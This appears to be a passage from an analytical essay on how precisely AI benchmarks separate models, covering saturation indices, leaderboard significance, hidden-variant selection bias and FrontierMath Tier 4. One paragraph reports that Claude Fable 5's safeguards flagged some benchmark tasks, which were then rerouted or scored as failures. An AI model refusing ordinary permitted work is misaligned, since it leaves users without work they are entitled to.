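*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) selected from 54 benchmarks using correlation alone. It could pick only 12 before every remaining benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one already picked. Such a rule favors noisy benchmarks, because noise lowers their correlation with all the others.

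### The bit rating of a suite

The rating of a suite's average requires its standard error. If w is each benchmark's weight and σ its standard error, and the errors are independent, then

standard error of the suite = √( sum of w²σ² ).

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the equal-weight version of this formula and states the assumption that the noise is independent across benchmarks. The benchmarks' scores can still be highly correlated, because the assumption concerns only the noise. Drawing each benchmark's questions separately makes the noise independent.

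The main index of Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks with 5,156 questions in total. For a rough calculation, suppose that all questions are pass-or-fail and that a model answers each question once and scores 50% on each benchmark. The standard error of the index is then 1.7 points, the same as for a single benchmark of about 840 questions, and the rating over the full range is 4.1 bits.

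Three benchmarks with 201 questions between them have 40% of the weight and cause 69% of the noise variance. The two largest have 4,000 questions and cause less than 2% of it. Doubling the number of questions in the three small benchmarks would add 0.3 bits, whereas doubling it in the two large ones would add less than 0.01. The number of questions in a suite is therefore a poor guide to its precision unless one also knows the weights.

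Suites that estimate a latent ability also gain precision from more benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) fits a capability scale to 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The standard error of capability ranges from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. The log-odds of the scores scatter around the fitted line with an estimated standard deviation of 0.449. If the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes were known exactly and every slope were 1, k scores would give a standard error of 0.449/√k. The median error would then correspond to about 11 scores, and four times as many would halve it, adding one bit.

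Adding benchmarks may improve precision less than it appears to, because Zhu's statistical model has no term for errors that benchmarks share. Neither does the model in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, although it gives each benchmark its own noise level. Claude models tend to exceed their predicted scores across software benchmarks, so their residuals on those benchmarks are correlated. If that correlation were 0.3, ten software benchmarks would give only as much precision as 2.7 independent ones, and a standard error calculated as if they were independent would be about half its true size.

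## Whether today's benchmarks can separate today's models

In late 2026, the leading AI models score within a few points of one another on many benchmarks, and some benchmarks have only a few dozen items. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many benchmarks still separate the best models. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level any model has reached.

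### A saturation index

For each of 60 text benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues took the five best published scores and calculated

normalized range = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of that difference

saturation index = exp( −normalized range² ).

The normalized range is a signal-to-noise ratio for the leaders alone. The index is 1 if all five scores are equal and approaches 0 as they spread apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high if the index is at least 0.7, meaning the range is less than 0.6 standard errors, and very high if it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 have high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high.

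Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated. The share with a high index rises from 43% of those released in the past two years to 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend is not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks are private, so the comparison could have missed even a large effect.

The index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so every benchmark meets the second half of the definition. A high index may therefore mean that models have mastered the task or that they all perform at the same mediocre level. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, found both cases. Mathematics benchmarks with high indices all had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks had high indices and top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes the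 second pattern to the ambiguity of writing tasks, but noisy grading could also produce it.

### Testing the index

The standard error in the index is deliberately too large. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items, n, with √n because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using n would give the largest ones very small standard errors. But large benchmarks do have smaller sampling errors. On a benchmark of 500 items, using √n makes the standard error 4.7 times as large, which lowers the effective number of bits by 2.2.

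Correlated items would justify some reduction in n, but not this much. For the six benchmarks whose correlations were estimated in the previous section, the effective item count is about 3 to 18 times √n.

Suppose the five best models on a 500-item benchmark score around 90% and span 5.3 points. The saturation index is then just above 0.7, which counts as high. But if the standard error is computed from all 500 items, the same span is 2.8 standard errors, and five equally good models would show a span that wide less than 5% of the time.

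Akhtar and colleagues checked how much the choice matters by restoring the full n. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The order of all 60 changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. Restoring n can only lower a benchmark's index, so at most 29 benchmarks could count as highly saturated with the same threshold.

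But restoring n does not fix the index, because noise alone spreads scores apart. The highest and lowest of five draws from a Gaussian distribution are 2.33σ apart on average, and the standard error of a difference between two scores is √2 × σ. Five equally good models with independent noise would therefore have an average normalized range of 2.33/√2, or about 1.6. That range gives an index of 0.07, which Akhtar and colleagues would call low saturation, even though the models are equally good. About one time in five, the scores would spread far enough for saturation to count as very low.

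Using √n happens to hide this problem to a degree that depends on the benchmark's size. The table shows the index for five equally good models whose scores have the average spread.

| Items | Inflation of the standard error | Bits hidden | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.3 times | 1.2 | 0.61 (moderate) | 0.07 (low) |
| 500 | 4.7 times | 2.2 | 0.89 (high) | 0.07 (low) |
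| 10,000 | 10 times | 3.3 | 0.97 (very high) | 0.07 (low) |

A sounder test would use the full n and compare the normalized range with the range expected from equally good models. If the noise is independent, five such models have a normalized range above 2.7 only 5% of the time.

The table also helps to interpret Akhtar and colleagues' finding that larger benchmarks tend to have lower indices. If the top five models were equally good on every benchmark, larger benchmarks would have higher ones instead. The leaders' scores on many of the larger benchmarks therefore probably differ by more than chance in the selection of items would explain, though differences in how developers ran the tests may account for some of the spread.

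### Neighbors on a leaderboard

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, tested individual rankings instead of whole benchmarks. They used the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 395 models and 28,659 items from six benchmarks, and examined 394 cases in which one model ranked just above another from a different provider. In 391 of them, the lead was not significant at the 5% level, even in a one-sided paired test of whether the higher-ranked model was better. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

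This result is weaker evidence about the benchmarks than it seems, because neighbors in a ranking of 395 models are bound to be close, however precise the test is. If every gap between neighbors were the median size and the standard error stayed the same, two models about ten places apart would differ significantly. The leaderboard could then still sort its models into a few dozen levels, even though a difference of one place means little.

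### The best of many variants

Yang and Chen are mainly concerned about a bias that error bars do not include. A developer can test many variants of a model privately and submit only the best, whose score is likely to reflect good luck as well as ability. They say Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a different platform before one release.

The size of this bias depends on how similar the variants are. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in two variants' scores. Noise that all variants share cannot help one of them win, so selection benefits only from the rest, which has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). The highest of 27 Gaussian draws averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so for 27 equally good variants

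average gain from selection ≈ 2.0 × σ × √(1 − ρ).

On a 500-item benchmark at 50% accuracy, the gain is 1.4 points if ρ is 0.90 and 3.3 points if ρ is 0.46. Testing the chosen variant on new items would remove this gain.

Both correlations come from five models that Yang and Chen fine-tuned from the same base and tested on two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU. The models' results had a correlation of 0.90 across all items pooled, but only 0.46 on the score used to rank them, which was the plain average of the two benchmarks. The average had a lower correlation because 91% of its noise came from GSM8K, where the models' results were much less alike. GSM8K has 1,319 items, while MMLU has 14,042. The correlation also depends on what counts as noise, and it rose to 0.92 for the average when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample.

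Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many there could be before a published lead stopped being significant. The top model on the first version of the leaderboard leads by 2.61 standard errors. By their simplest calculation, that lead would remain significant with 13 to 17 hidden variants if the correlation between variants were between 0.42 and 0.56. With 27 variants, it would remain significant only if the correlation were at least 0.69, or at least 0.85 after allowing for error in the other estimates. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on the leaderboard's second version remained significant with 27 variants under all their main adjustments.

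### A benchmark in which a third of the items separate nobody

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) analyzes twelve models on IndiaFinBench, a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The models scored between 75.1% and 89.7% when a program compared their answers with reference texts. On 148 questions (36.5%), either every model was right or every model was wrong, so those questions did not separate any two models. A third of the questions accounted for 69% of the disagreements between models.

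Pall correctly concludes that a gap between two models depends on fewer questions than the nominal 406. But a paired standard error already accounts for this, so deleting the 148 questions would barely change any paired test. Deleting them would make the benchmark cheaper to run for these models, but might remove questions that would separate weaker or stronger ones.

The twelve models form 66 pairs. Pall found a significant difference at the 5% level in 36 of them, and in 15 or 16 after correcting for the number of tests, depending on the random resampling. The questions come from only 34 documents, so they are not fully independent. When Pall resampled groups of related documents instead of single questions, 29 pairs differed significantly before correction and 11 after.

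On this benchmark, using the same noise figure for every pair of models gives almost exactly the same results as the question-level analysis, even though the noise varies from pair to pair. Two models disagree on 22.9% of the 406 questions on average, so the standard error of the gap between their scores is about √(0.229/406), or 2.4 points. With this standard error, 34 differences are significant before the correction and 15 after it. The minimum detectable difference is 6.7 points.

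The benchmark's largest problem, which none of these tests detects, is that its ranking depends on how answers are scored. Pall also had a small language model from an unrelated family judge the same answers, except on yes-or-no questions. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of −0.27 with the original ones, not significantly different from zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth place to first. The original program often rejected answers that the judge considered correct but differently worded, such as an amount of money without its currency symbol. Each method can give a reasonably precise ranking even though the two rankings have almost nothing in common.

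### The frontier in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were almost level at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026. Their predecessors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were two points apart, and *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts GPT-5.6 Sol another two points lower. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65% on a round of tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes. In a later round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two models and four others, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

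Small leads on this index are unreliable. Epoch AI estimates all models' values together, so new results for other models can shift a model's value even if it hasn't been retested. Benchmarks also do little to separate models that score near the maximum. By the earlier calculation for FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 95% locates a model only to within about 2 to 4 index points, which is at least as large as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

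FrontierMath Tier 4 has since reached that point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a score of 98%. The software company Vellum reproduces a more precise table from the same announcement, with 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages match 40, 36, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41, so the revised version probably has 41 problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that AI models have now solved every problem at least once and that Epoch AI considers the tier saturated.

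With so few problems, even a lead of almost ten points is not significant. GPT-6 Astra missed one problem and Claude Fable 5.1 missed five. If Claude Fable 5.1 also missed the problem GPT-6 Astra missed, the two models differ on four problems, all solved by GPT-6 Astra. Two equally good models would split four problems this unevenly 12.5% of the time. If the misses do not overlap, the models differ on six problems, split five to one, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time. Only Claude Opus 5 is significantly worse than GPT-6 Astra.

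The benchmark is even less useful for future models. A perfect score would beat GPT-6 Astra by one problem. A model has to miss at least six problems to differ significantly from a perfect model, so Tier 4 cannot reliably distinguish any two models that solve 36 or more problems.

The usual remedy is a harder benchmark. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 mathematics problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Over the full range of scores, 68 items give a bit rating of about 2.3. However, models may at first score near 0% on a benchmark this hard, and scores near 0% separate models no better than scores near 100%.

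Broader suites disagree about which model is best. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first. Noise could explain part of the disagreement. GDPx has 206 tasks, so the standard error of an overall score near 50% could be as large as 3.5 points. The tasks cover eleven fields, with about 19 tasks in each, so the standard error for a single field could be nearly 12 points.

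On the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-6.2 Astra has about 62 points, Gemini 4 Carbon has 60, Claude Opus 5.5 has 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol has 57. If the index has a standard error of about 1.7 points, as estimated in the previous section, the gap between two models has a standard error of 2.4 points, or about 1.7 if pairing halves the variance. GPT-6.2 Astra's five-point lead over its predecessor, GPT-6.2 Sol, is then significant, but its lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is not.

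Evaluators' choices can change a model's score by as much as the gaps between models' scores. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, the evaluator could either pass it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Claude Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. If Claude Opus 4.8 solved half of those tasks, the choice would change the score by about four points.

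The evaluation organization METR has also found the newest models hard to assess. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### Ratings for three current benchmarks

Published scores are enough for rough ratings of current benchmarks. For example, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports scores with error bars for APEX-SWE, a set of software-engineering tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June 2026, and the next four models scored 45.3%, 41.5%, 41.3% and 40.8%. The error bars are about 6.3 points either way, so σ is about 3.2 points if they are 95% intervals.

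The table lists each benchmark's bit rating over the full range of scores, using the noise near 50% accuracy. For the narrower ranges, it uses the information form, ½ log2(observed variance / σ²), where σ is the noise at the models' actual scores.

| Benchmark | Bit rating over 0–100% | Information, all listed models | Information, selected close models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaFinBench | 3.5 bits | 1.2 bits (twelve models) | 0.8 bits (top five) |
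| APEX-SWE | 3.2 bits | 1.7 bits (five models) | 0 bits (second to fifth) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 1.9 bits | 1.0 bits (four models) | 0.4 bits (top three) |

APEX-SWE gives the most information about its whole group but the least about the models with close scores. Nearly all of its 1.7 bits come from Claude Fable 5's 20-point lead, which is 4.5 standard errors. The other four models' scores have a variance of 4.3, less than half the noise variance of 10.3, so the benchmark provides no evidence that these four differ.

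The information figures are rough. They treat the noise in different models' scores as independent, but the models answer the same items, so the relevant noise variance may be only half as large. That would add half a bit to every positive figure in the last two columns and leave the result for the four close APEX-SWE models at zero. With only three to five models, the observed spread is also uncertain by about half a bit. IndiaFinBench's twelve models give a better estimate for their group, but they are much older than the frontier models of late 2026.

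### What right-or-wrong scoring discards

Even when every model solves an item, they may solve it in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether those differences reveal which models are more capable. It uses transcripts, the full records of models' answers, including their written reasoning and tool use where available.

The researchers divided existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity into easy and hard items. An item counted as easy if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it. For 16 newer models, they tried to predict each model's latent ability on the hard items using only transcripts of easy items it had solved. Because all of these answers were correct, their scores contained no information.

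In the most successful method, a language model compared transcripts in pairs and judged which showed more capability. Older models with known abilities were used to convert these judgments into predictions of the new models' abilities. The predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the transcripts added ½ log2(1.37/0.26), or 1.2 bits, to scores that provided none. Scoring each transcript separately worked much less well, as did measuring simple features such as transcript length.

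The 1.2 bits probably overstate how well transcripts separate new models from one another. New models are usually better than those of the previous half-year, and the baseline doesn't account for this. Adding the usual rate of progress to the baseline would reduce its error, so part of the improvement over the baseline may come from detecting that the new models are better as a group.

The improvement over the baseline also varied by field and was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. In coding, the squared error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, equivalent to about two bits. In mathematics it fell from 1.32 to 0.42, but the method had not beaten the baseline in several earlier periods.

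Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. Removing that reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the squared error in coding, cybersecurity and science. This limits the method for frontier models, because companies usually hide their full reasoning. But in a coding test with the reasoning hidden, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

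The method failed most clearly in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. When the judges used models from late 2024 for comparison, they underestimated the new models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, compared with a typical error of about 0.5 units for the 16 models in the main test. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts roughly halved the squared error but left it far above the error for other models released in the same period.
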